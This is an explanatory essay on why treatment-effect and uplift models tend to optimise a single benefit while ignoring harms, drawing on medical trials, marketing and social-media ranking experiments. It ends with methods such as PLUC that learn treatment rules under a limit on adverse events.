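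People at higher cardiovascular risk gained more from intensive blood pressure treatment, but most of those with a large predicted benefit also had a larger predicted increase in adverse events. In Healio's *SPRINT patients at most risk derive greatest benefit from intensive BP lowering* (2021), Bress and colleagues describe the two as "highly correlated" but still conclude that people at higher risk should have priority for intensive treatment.

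Two hypothetical patients show why the correlation matters. Intensive treatment lowers Ann's risk of a cardiovascular event by 1 percentage point and raises her risk of an adverse event by 0.5 points. It lowers Ben's cardiovascular risk by 4 points and raises his risk of an adverse event by 3. Ranking by benefit alone puts Ben first. If an adverse event is as bad as a cardiovascular event, Ben's net gain is 1 point and Ann's is 0.5. If it is 1.5 times as bad, Ann still gains 0.25 points but Ben loses 0.5, so only Ann should be treated.

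Many people would consider a heart attack worse than a temporary kidney problem, which supports treating Ben, in line with what Bress and colleagues recommend. A model of benefit alone would lead to the same decision here, but nobody could know that without estimating the harm. Someone more afraid of kidney damage than of a heart attack might reasonably decline treatment.

### Why analysts leave harms out

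Trial design is part of the explanation. Investigators choose a primary endpoint in advance, enrol enough patients to measure the treatment's effect on it and record it carefully for everyone, so later analysts have this outcome ready to use. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa adopted SPRINT's primary endpoint and added events to the ACCORD-BP outcome to match it.

Serious adverse events are often too rare to model separately for different kinds of patient. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 5,000 people and a placebo to another 5,000, and the drug raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 1.5%. About 75 people on the drug would have a serious bleed, compared with about 50 on the placebo. In a subgroup containing a tenth of the patients, only about seven or eight people on the drug and five on the placebo would have one. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in risk would run from roughly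 −0.9 to +1.9 percentage points, so the drug might be preventing bleeds in this subgroup or almost tripling them.

Rarity doesn't explain the omission in SPRINT, however, where there were 481 treatment-related adverse events to set against 600 cardiovascular events.

Trials also measure harms less carefully than benefits, as Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) explain in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. A trial may measure the benefit with standard laboratory tests while neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, but collect adverse effects through a questionnaire that few participants complete, after they have learned which treatment they had. Checklists and active monitoring detect many more adverse events than waiting for patients to report them. A trial that misses half the bleeds in both groups will also halve the apparent increase in bleeding. If some hospitals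 keep better records than others, a model may wrongly predict that the drug is more dangerous for the kinds of patient those hospitals treat.

Many trials exclude the people most likely to suffer harm, and few last long enough to detect harms that take years to appear. Loke and colleagues therefore recommend using observational studies to look for new, rare or long-term effects. Machine-learning methods have trouble with long-term observational data because doctors change a patient's treatment in response to the patient's condition, which also affects later outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their review, no machine-learning method could estimate individualised effects on the time until an event while allowing for this.

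Researchers who develop these methods also have little incentive to model harm, because the standard measures of success use one outcome at a time. A model that identified which patients would bleed because of a drug would not score any higher on a test based on strokes.

The remaining obstacle is that there is no agreed way to weigh one outcome against another, as Ann and Ben illustrate. The comparison of blood thinners that counted strokes, major bleeding and deaths together treated a major bleed as being as bad as a death. Health economists have a better-developed method. Zhang and colleagues describe cost-effectiveness models that can include survival, quality of life, adverse events and costs. But these models are meant to help payers decide what to fund, and a particular patient may care much more or less about a given harm than the models' weights imply.

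Sometimes a prediction makes it unnecessary to decide how much of one outcome to give up for another. Selby and colleagues describe an analysis of two operations for bleeding around the brain. More patients could function well after two months if surgeons filled the weak artery with coils, but clipping it made another bleed or operation less likely over the next ten years. For 6% of patients, the choice is easy because the model predicted that clipping would give strong long-term protection with a negligible difference in functioning. Most other patients still have to decide how much short-term functioning they would give up for long-term safety. Some newer methods avoid weighing benefit against harm by capping the adverse events that a policy may cause.

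### Leaving harms to the doctor

Defenders of benefit-only models can reply that a model is not supposed to make the decision. The doctor looks at the estimated benefit, thinks about the side effects and talks to the patient. To see when this works, let h(x) be the increase in the risk of an adverse event for patients with characteristics x, and let w be how bad the event is compared with the outcome that the treatment prevents. Treatment is then worthwhile if

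τ(x) > w·h(x)

If the harm is about the same for everyone, h(x) is roughly constant, and the doctor needs only a higher cut-off for τ(x). Someone who thinks the side effects are as bad as a 2-point increase in stroke risk should take the drug if it lowers that risk by more than 2 points. A model of benefit alone is then enough, as long as the doctor sees the estimated benefit and not just a recommendation to treat. Similar reasoning underlies guidelines that reserve riskier treatments for patients at higher risk.

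Weighing benefit against harm is also easy when there is no benefit, because the doctor doesn't have to decide how much harm a benefit would justify. One of the risk models that Selby and colleagues reviewed concerned apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients with cancer. The drug roughly halved the rate of clots in the trial as a whole, but the two-thirds of patients at lowest risk got no benefit and had more bleeding.

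The reply is much weaker when harm varies between patients in ways that the doctor can't see. In SPRINT, the patients who stood to benefit most also tended to face the largest increase in adverse events, so a doctor who adjusted a personalised estimate of benefit by the average rate of side effects would underestimate the risk to those patients. The doctor also can't correct a decision that someone else has already made. Inoue recommends the high-benefit approach partly to allocate scarce medical resources, and a health service that used it to decide who is eligible would be comparing patients before any of them saw a doctor.

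A doctor who weighs adverse events after the model has estimated the benefit also can't detect harm on the outcome the model maximises, such as strokes caused by a drug that prevents more strokes than it causes.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

The results in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) suggest that fitting a second model for harm would often fail. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on two trials of aspirin for people who had just had a stroke. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106. Both had found that aspirin slightly lowers the risk of death or another stroke.

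In their main test, Chen and colleagues fitted each method to two-thirds of the patients in the international trial and checked its predictions on the rest. The outcome was death or dependency after six months. Nobody can check a prediction for one patient, so they used measures that compare groups. For one of these, the c-for-benefit, they paired treated and untreated patients with the same predicted effect, and took the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed effect. The score is the probability that, of two pairs with different observed effects, the pair with the larger observed effect also had the larger predicted effect. Again, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

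They also used a calibration score, which is 1 if the predicted effects match those observed in each group of patients, zero if the model does no better than assuming the trial's average effect for everyone, and negative if it does worse. Here are the results for five methods, ordered by calibration on new patients, worst first. The T-learner fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtracts their predictions. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) adds together the predictions of many small decision trees.

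| Method | c-for-benefit, training data | c-for-benefit, new patients | Calibration, training data | Calibration, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |

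The random forest seemed almost perfect on the patients it was trained on but was no better than guessing on new ones. No method scored above 0.524 on the c-for-benefit for new patients. Of the 16 methods with a calibration score, 14 did worse on new patients than assuming the same effect for everyone. The X-learner with BART did best. Its calibration score was respectable and hardly changed on new patients, though its c-for-benefit was barely above 0.5. The methods did no better when Chen and colleagues trained them on one trial and tested them on the other.

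One possible explanation is that aspirin's effect hardly varies between stroke patients, or varies with something the trials did not record, in which case there was little for any method to find. Chen and colleagues cite some evidence that the effect does vary, for instance between men and postmenopausal women. In their simulations, logistic regression recovered the true effects when its assumptions were correct, so the stroke results don't prove that personalised estimates are always worthless. But the estimates from all 17 methods differed substantially between patients, and someone who looked only at these differences would have concluded that aspirin helped some people and harmed others.

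Estimating effects on adverse events would usually be even harder. Aspirin increased bleeding so little that the increase was not statistically significant in either trial, although each had about 20,000 patients. If these methods can't reliably rank patients by aspirin's effect on death or dependency, there is little reason to trust them to identify the patients in whom it causes bleeding.

Wrongly predicting that a treatment will cause harm is also dangerous. Chen and colleagues divided patients into those a model predicted would benefit from aspirin and those it predicted would get no benefit or be harmed. In the training data, the second group did worse with aspirin than without it, but the pattern did not hold up in new patients. A doctor who followed the model would have withheld a useful treatment. Chen and colleagues warn that following such predictions could produce worse results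 than treating everyone.

It may work better to predict each patient's risk of bleeding without the drug, then multiply it by the average proportional increase found in trials to get the added risk. Predicting who will have a bad outcome is easier than predicting whom a treatment will affect, and even simple methods predicted the stroke patients' outcomes well. If a drug raises the risk of bleeding by half, a patient with a 1% risk faces an extra 0.5 points and a patient with a 6% risk faces an extra 3. This approach requires trials that record bleeding properly, and it assumes that the proportional increase is the same for everyone, which may be wrong. But it gives the doctor an h(x) to weigh against the benefit without relying on a causal forest to find a pattern in a handful of bleeds.

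## Why recommendation and marketing systems usually optimise one measure

Online platforms can run their own trials, whereas medical researchers usually have to rely on the outcomes recorded in somebody else's. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which came out of a workshop for 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. With so many experiments, a platform could study side effects far more thoroughly than a drug trial can. But platforms decide most product changes using a single measure, such as clicks, purchases or the share of users who come back each day.

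### How uplift modelling works

Marketers call the CATE-maximising rule uplift modelling. Meta (2022) describes how it decided which Instagram users should get a daily notification about new stories. An older model predicted how likely each person was to click, and Meta dropped notifications to those with the lowest predictions. But many of the likely clickers used Instagram so much that they would have seen the stories anyway.

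Meta therefore ran an experiment in which it randomly dropped half of the notifications that were ready to send. It used the results to train a neural network to estimate, for each user i,

uᵢ = Pr(active if sent) − Pr(active if dropped)

This is τ(x) with activity on Instagram as the outcome. Meta then sends the notifications with the highest estimates. Because notifications arrive one at a time, in practice it compares each estimate with a cut-off that keeps the share sent constant.

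Suppose one person opens the app on 95% of days when they get a notification and 94% of days when they don't, while another opens it on 40% and 30% of those days. The first person may well be more likely to click, but the notification has ten times as much effect on the second. Meta reports that the new model sent far fewer notifications than the old one with no decline in engagement. It also claims that the user experience improved, though the only evidence it gives is the drop in notifications.

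Retailers and insurers follow the same steps with purchases or renewals as the outcome. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) compares the estimated benefit with the cost of contact. A $2 phone call that raises the chance of a $50 profit by 3 percentage points brings in $1.50 on average, so the firm should not make it. The experiment also costs money, because the firm has to ignore some good prospects and contact some poor ones.

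Researchers usually judge an uplift model by how well it ranks people on one outcome. Several of the methods in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) are designed to maximise the area under the uplift curve, which measures how many extra responses a firm gains by contacting the highest-ranked people first. One data set used in the survey, from a promotional email campaign, records only whether customers visited and whether they converted. As in medicine, predicting side effects does not improve a model's score on such a test.

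### Sleeping dogs

Marketing has its own names for the four types of person. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) calls them sure things (fine either way), persuadables (helped), do-not-disturbs (harmed) and lost causes (badly off either way). Do-not-disturbs, also known as sleeping dogs, would have bought or renewed if the firm had left them alone.

An uplift model can find some of them. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) studies an insurance company that phoned some clients and not others. The calls raised the rate of the desired response by 5.94 percentage points among the fifth of clients the model ranked highest, and reduced it by 6.02 points among the fifth it ranked lowest. The model could separate these clients because they differed in characteristics the company had on file, such as age, marital status and number of mortgages. If an insurer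 phoned everybody, the losses in the lowest-ranked fifth would roughly cancel the gains in the highest-ranked fifth.

The model identifies sleeping dogs only in groups where they outnumber the persuadables. A fall of 6 points among the lowest-ranked clients means the calls put off at least 6% of them, allowing for sampling error. But a rise of 6 points among the highest-ranked clients could mean the calls persuaded 16% and put off 10%, and the rule would still be to phone them all.

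If the 10% are people who recently argued with the company about a claim, a model with access to a record of disputes could exclude them from the list, much as the blood test would protect allergic patients in the two-treatment example. But if they are put off by being phoned during dinner, no data identifies them, so they stay on the list.

### A phone call that raised cancellations

Contacting customers sometimes drives away more of them than it keeps. For *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) worked with a South American mobile phone company whose customers could leave at any time. They selected 64,147 customers who regularly spent more than the monthly credit in their plan. Each would have saved money over the previous three months on at least one of two plans with a higher fixed fee.

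The company phoned a random 54,089 of these customers to recommend the plans, and offered an extra $15 of credit a month for three months to anyone who switched within a month. It did not contact the other 10,058. Managers hoped that customers on a cheaper plan for their usage would be more likely to stay. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers it phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the others. The difference of 3.6 percentage points amounts to about 1,900 extra departures.

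The campaign looked like a success on other measures. Of the customers the company phoned, 9.6% changed plan, compared with 6.5% of the rest. Only 828 people accepted the offer, but just 5.9% of them later left. Ascarza and colleagues warn against comparing those 828 with the control group, because people who already meant to leave had little reason to accept.

They also compared customers at the extremes of two characteristics: how much their spending varied from month to month and how far it exceeded their credit.

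| Variation in spending | Spending above credit | Left, not phoned | Left, phoned | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 (1.9) |
| High | High | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 (1.8) |
| Low | High | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 (1.6) |
| Low | Low | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 (1.6) |

Ascarza and colleagues recommend aiming such campaigns at customers like those in the last row. But the 95% confidence interval for that row runs from about −3.7 to +2.4 points, so it is weak evidence that the call kept anybody. The evidence in the first two rows is much clearer. Across the whole dataset, customers with variable or falling spending were more likely to leave even without the call, and the call increased departures most among them. Firms commonly aim retention campaigns at the customers at greatest risk of leaving, but here that would have meant phoning some of the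 customers the call was most likely to drive away.

Calls can also reduce departures, as in the trial reported in *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, where a telecommunications company phoned customers who seemed likely to leave and cut the departure rate by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the plan recommendation did harm because it reminded customers how much they were spending and overcame their inertia. Even customers who rejected the offer changed plans more often than the control group, which supports this explanation. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for who was likely to reject the offer.

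It is less clear that the call harmed the sleeping dogs, except in the sense that they did something the company didn't want. Their plans had cost them more than necessary, and some may have found a better deal with a competitor, though the researchers could not observe where they went. A company that maximises retention should stop calling these customers and let them go on overpaying.

### What people click on and what they want to see

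The software that ranks a social media feed usually predicts what a person will do rather than estimating uplift. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical formula as a weighted sum of the predicted chances that the user will click on a post, like it and so on. Engineers estimate treatment effects when they test a new version of the formula on a random group of users to decide whether to launch it.

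Ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms value engagement only as a means to bring people back. He also notes that the most engaging posts often score badly for quality, because people are drawn to clickbait and misleading headlines and then disappointed by them.

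Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated each tweet, in random order and without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

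In the 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues report the effects of Twitter's ranking in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. The tweets it selected expressed more anger (+0.47), were more partisan (+0.24), and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (+0.24). Reading them made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17). People were slightly more likely to want the ranked tweets overall (+0.06), but less likely to want the political ones (−0.18).

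Participants in the audit rated the engagement-ranked feed very slightly better overall, but worse for political content. The audit doesn't show lasting damage, and Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation within three months. The audit's participants, recruited online, were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

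Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, the result was less angry and partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), suggests how a gap arises between what people click on and what they want. The values expressed by the accounts people followed matched their own fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values promoted by the ranking were slightly negatively correlated with their own (−0.15). Replies may be part of the reason, because people often reply to posts they object to, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted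 like. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Epstein and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the weights. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose correlation was slightly positive in a second study.

### A gain that became a loss

Even a firm that cares only about its own measure can go wrong by measuring too early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms had demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, users without these protections were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz and give no figure for it. If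 it is right, a manager who judged the test after a month would have removed the protections and eventually lost the activity they were trying to gain.

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that researchers publish them because they are interesting. Across 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result had reversed.

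This is good evidence that short tests usually point the right way, but it is less reassuring about side effects. The first exception on the workshop's list is changes to content quality, where one would expect harm to users to show up, and two months is short compared with two years. The long tests are also an unrepresentative sample, because teams stop a test early if the results are very bad. All these comparisons use outcomes the firm cares about, so a change that brings people back every day but makes them miserable would count as a success at both two weeks and two months.

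### Why one measure persists

Platforms' interests only partly overlap with their users' interests. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* traces the reliance on engagement to advertising, which pays platforms for attention. Keeping users entertained is too vague a goal to determine which post should come next, so platforms use clicks and viewing time instead. An extra hour of viewing earns the same revenue whether or not the viewer regrets it. Maximising retention may not make a platform look after its users either. Defenders can argue that it does because dissatisfied users leave, but the phone customers who kept overpaying until somebody called are a reason to doubt this.

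Many harms also go unrecorded. A platform automatically logs every click, but not a bad night's sleep or a quarrel with a relative. Some harms can even be recorded as activity. When Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results, they put more effort into refining their searches and only gradually began to come back less often.

Detecting a change in how people feel requires a large survey. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a platform needs about 6,300 survey answers from each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A large platform could collect that many answers for a major redesign, but hardly for each of 10,000 experiments a year.

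Spillovers are harder still to detect. If a new formula rewards angry posts, some writers will produce more of them, and people in both groups of the experiment will read those posts, so comparing the groups misses the change. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues refuse to conclude from the small effects on well-being that platforms have no effect on society.

Finally, most tests are short. Sigerson and colleagues put the usual range at three days to three months. Running every test for a year would delay useful changes as well as harmful ones, and the product would have changed by the time the results came in.

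### Guardrails

Firms do monitor side effects, using guardrail metrics. These are secondary measures that a change is not supposed to worsen, such as complaints, crashes or cancellations. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments on a programming assistant that aimed partly to replace two models with one while maintaining performance on the guardrail metrics.

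Guardrails vary in how strict they are. *A/B Agent* (2026) scores each experiment by adding up the weighted gains on the main metrics and subtracting a penalty for losses on the guardrails, so a large enough rise in sales can make up for a rise in complaints. *AgentX* (2026), which describes automated testing for a commercial recommender, uses tiers instead. Severe deterioration blocks a change, a moderate warning sends it to a person for review, and some metrics are only monitored. Its designers were at least as worried about rejecting good changes as about accepting bad ones.

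A guardrail protects only against harms that somebody measures and that appear before the test ends. The Copilot experiments lasted between five and 14 days. The engineers also did not adjust their significance tests for the number of metrics. If a team watches 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time, and managers may learn to ignore the alarms. A team can just as easily miss a real harm, because a metric may be too noisy to show a significant decline after a week.

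Spillovers can also distort guardrails. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests methods for choosing between options when users affect one another, and counts how often the chosen option breaks the guardrail. The target is at most 5% of choices. One of the methods can decline to choose.

### Surveys and holdout groups

A more direct remedy is to ask users what they think and use their answers in the ranking formula. Meta describes doing this in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The company asked a random sample of people how well the video they had just watched matched their interests, then trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than ten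 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

These results suggest that the conflict between engagement and stated preferences is not inevitable. But more than a third of the videos that the model identifies as matching users' interests still don't, and Meta acknowledges that bias remains in who gets the survey and how. The choice of survey question also matters, because a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep them up late.

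Firms tend to prefer survey questions whose answers predict whether people will come back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a survey measure designed for this, which improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day experiment. Users' opinions then affect the ranking mainly because they improve the forecast of retention. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) similarly justifies sending fewer and more varied notifications on the grounds that they get higher engagement rates.

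Holdout groups let a platform measure long-term effects. The platform keeps a random group of users on the old version for months or years after everyone else has moved to the new one. At least seven of the platforms that Sigerson and colleagues discuss have tested a single feature for three months or more. Facebook spent over a year testing a filter that let through only relevant notifications. Time on the platform fell at first, but by the end of the year people with the filter were spending more time there than people without it.

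Because holdouts are expensive to maintain, platforms use them for only a few important features. They often make other changes during the test, so nobody can tell which change caused the result. Experiments also over-represent heavy users and may miss people who rarely visit or have already stopped using the platform. For all other features, firms forecast the long-run effect from the short-run one, but teams can game the short-run measure. One workshop participant pointed out that activity after seven days may predict activity after 60 days, but not if a team raises it by sending everybody a notification every seven days.

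Guardrails, surveys and holdouts also normally report an average for all users. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a 1% change overall may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos, for example, may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A platform can look for such harm if it knows which users to examine. Researchers have described a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it. That change would not have helped a vulnerable person whose viewing looked ordinary.

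## The view that side effects should be measured as outcomes of their own

Several groups of statisticians think that maximising expected outcomes in medicine is fine as long as the objective includes every outcome that matters. If a blood thinner causes bleeding and the model includes only strokes, they would add bleeds to the objective and still maximise the expected outcome. Meta does the same when it adds survey answers to a ranking formula. Its system still maximises an average, but the average now includes something users say they want.

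This fits the theory behind the CATE-maximising rule, since Athey and Wager take Y to be a person's utility, which could include anything the person cares about. The rule then becomes the one a doctor could use to weigh bleeds against strokes, which is to treat if τ(x) > w·h(x), where h(x) is the added risk of a bleed and w is how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. An analyst can also allow for a stroke and a bleed together being worse than the sum of the two. This requires knowing how often the same patient has both under the same option, which can be measured in a trial, but not what would have happened to that patient under the other option.

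The hard part is deciding how much bleeding a prevented stroke is worth. An analyst can set a weight in advance, cap the number of adverse events, or show patients the reasonable options and let them choose.

### One score with the patient's own weights

Butler, Laber, Davis and Kosorok (2018), in *Incorporating patient preferences into estimation of optimal individualized treatment rules*, combine the outcomes into a single utility. They let the weights vary between patients and estimate them from patients' reported preferences. Two people with identical medical records can then get different recommendations because one is more afraid of bleeding.

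A patient doesn't always have to give an exact weight. For Ben, the hypothetical patient who gains 4 points and risks 3, treatment is worthwhile if he thinks an adverse event is less than 4/3 (about 1.3) times as bad as a cardiovascular event. For Ann, whose figures are 1 point and 0.5 points, the break-even weight is 2. A doctor could tell each of them their break-even weight and ask whether their own would be higher or lower.

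In *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object to composite utilities because the choice of weights is often subjective and because a rule that maximises a weighted score can't strictly control how many adverse events occur.

One way to avoid numerical weights is to rank the outcomes. The win ratio, which Pocock and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares treated patients with untreated ones on the most serious outcome first, such as death, and moves to the next outcome only if there is a tie. But a patient who dies a day later than their counterpart counts as the winner, even if they bled far more.

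### A limit on adverse events

Wang, Fu and Zeng (2017), in *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk*, instead maximise the benefit subject to a limit on the average risk. Let α be the largest acceptable increase in the share of people who have the adverse event. The planner then looks for the policy that

maximises E[π(X)·τ(X)] subject to E[π(X)·h(X)] ≤ α

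To solve this, imagine charging the policy a price λ for each unit of added risk. Its score is then E[π(X)·(τ(X) − λ·h(X))]. By the argument that led to the CATE-maximising rule, the policy with the highest score treats everyone for whom

τ(x) > λ·h(x)

At λ = 0, this is the CATE-maximising rule. If that rule exceeds the risk limit α, the planner raises λ until the added risk falls to α. No other policy within the limit can then have a larger benefit, because a policy with more benefit and no more risk would score higher after the risk penalty, and the chosen policy already has the highest score.

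The condition looks like the one for a composite utility, τ(x) > w·h(x), but w is a judgement about how bad the adverse event is, whereas λ results from the limit and the makeup of the population.

Suppose there are 3,000 patients in three equal groups. Treatment increases the chance of a good outcome in every group, and also the risk of an adverse event.

| Group | Benefit, τ | Added risk, h | Benefit per unit of risk |
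|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |

The CATE-maximising rule treats everyone, because every τ is positive. This produces 350 more good outcomes and 150 more adverse events than treating nobody.

If the added risk is limited to 0.02, or 60 extra adverse events, the planner should treat the groups in order of benefit per unit of risk until reaching the limit. Treating groups 1 and 3 adds 30 adverse events. The limit allows another 30, so the planner can also treat 250 people in group 2, a quarter of the group. Since the records don't distinguish between people in the same group, the planner has to choose the 250 at random.

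| Rule | Who gets treatment | Mean benefit | Mean added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATE-maximising | everyone | 0.117 | 0.05 |
| Average added risk at most 0.02 | groups 1 and 3, a quarter of group 2 | 0.092 | 0.02 |
| Added risk at most 0.02 for each patient | groups 1 and 3 | 0.083 | 0.01 |

The average limit reduces adverse events by 60% and the benefit by only 21%, because it mostly withholds treatment from the group with the worst ratio of benefit to risk. A planner who ranked people by benefit alone would have treated group 2 before group 3.

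The example partly supports Liu and colleagues. With a weight of 0.8, the planner would treat everyone in group 2, and there would be 150 extra adverse events. With a weight of 0.9, the planner would treat no one in group 2, and there would be 30. A small change in a weight that nobody knows exactly therefore changes the number of extra adverse events fivefold, whereas a limit keeps that number at or below the level the planner chooses.

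But choosing a limit α is no less subjective than choosing a weight, because the limit implies a weight without stating it. Compared with treating everyone, a limit of 0.02 avoids 90 adverse events but loses 75 good outcomes. That makes sense only if an adverse event is at least 0.83 times as bad as missing a good outcome. A planner should treat all of group 2 if they think it is less bad than that, and none of the group if they think it is worse. Treating a quarter is never better than both alternatives unless the limit itself matters, for instance because a regulator will withdraw the drug if adverse events exceed it.

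*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) puts the same kind of limit on the harm rate, which is much harder to estimate than a rate of bleeding.

### How PLUC works

So far the planner has known τ(x) and h(x). *Policy learning under constraint* introduces PLUC, a method for learning a rule with a limit on adverse events from ordinary medical records, in which doctors chose the treatments. PLUC's main assumptions are that the records contain everything relevant to the doctors' choices and that treatment doesn't lower the risk of the adverse event for any kind of patient. The method has five steps.

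1. Divide the patients at random into three equal parts. Use one part to fit models that predict the main outcome, the adverse event and the probability of treatment.
2. Choose a price λ. Use another part to find a score ψ(x), between −1 and 1, that minimises the average of ψ(x)² − 2ψ(x)·τ(x) + λ·p(x)·h(x), where p(x) is the probability of treatment that the score implies. The search begins with a score of −1 for everyone, which means treating nobody, and repeatedly mixes in whichever simple function improves the result most.
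3. Adjust the predictions from the first step to remove bias in the quantity being minimised, and search again. Repeat this a few times.
4. Do the same for other values of λ and for several ways of turning scores into probabilities.
5. Use the last part of the data to estimate the value and the added risk of each resulting policy. Discard any policy whose added risk might exceed α, judging by the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. Of those that remain, choose the one with the highest lower bound on its value. If none remain, treat nobody.

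The expression in step 2 may look arbitrary, but it leads back to the rule derived above. When λ = 0, the best score is simply ψ(x) = τ(x). The simplest way to turn a score into a probability is p(x) = (1 + ψ(x))/2. If the search is flexible enough, setting the derivative to zero then gives

ψ(x) = τ(x) − (λ/4)·h(x)

The patient is more likely than not to get treatment when the benefit exceeds a multiple of the added risk.

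These probabilities make the policy cautious. Someone whose chance of a good outcome rises by 20 percentage points with treatment has only a 60% chance of being treated under this formula, even when λ = 0. PLUC can also turn the probabilities into yes/no recommendations by recommending treatment for everyone above a cut-off, which it chooses using the same two confidence bounds.

The safety margin in step 5 can make the limit considerably stricter. Suppose the last part of the data contains 1,000 patients, half on each option, and adverse events occur in 25% of untreated patients and 35% of treated ones. For a policy that treats everyone, the upper bound would be nearly 5 percentage points above the estimated increase, so the policy would pass a limit of 10 points only if the estimate were about 5 or less. With 6,000 patients, the margin falls to about 2 points.

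### PLUC in simulations

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, who developed PLUC, tested it only on simulated patients. They generated 50 data sets each of 3,000, 6,000 and 18,000 patients, and set the limit at 10 percentage points. They then measured the true value and added risk of each policy on another million simulated patients, for whom they knew both potential outcomes.

In the main simulation, treatment helps people whose first two characteristics add up to less than 1, and the added risk rises with the second characteristic. Untreated people have a 25% risk of the adverse event. The formulas imply that the CATE-maximising rule would raise this risk by about 13 percentage points, so the limit makes a difference.

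PLUC's policies reliably stayed within the limit and came closer to the best possible policy as the samples grew. The yes/no recommendations often achieved more benefit than the probabilities behind them, as expected when the probabilities are so cautious, but their results varied more between data sets. The bias correction in step 3, the most elaborate part of the method, made little difference. It noticeably improved the average value only in the main simulation, and even there the yes/no recommendations were about as good without it.

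Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also compared PLUC with BR-O, one of two methods that Wang and colleagues proposed. According to Doubleday (2021), the other, BR-M, estimates the effects on benefit and risk and derives the rule from them. BR-O searches for the rule directly. In the comparison, BR-O was practical only for the samples of 3,000, and in many runs it did not converge.

| Simulated setting | BR-O runs that failed, out of 50 | BR-O compared with PLUC when it worked |
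|---|---|---|
| Benefit and risk change gradually | 33 | sometimes more benefit, but exceeded the limit |
| Benefit and risk change abruptly | 26 | similar |
| Added risk always far below the limit | 0 | better |
| Realistic patient characteristics | 11 | high benefit, with a few violations |

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair. Wang and colleagues developed BR-O for randomised trials, which are usually smaller, and it needed several changes to run on these data. But it had the advantage of using the true treatment probabilities.

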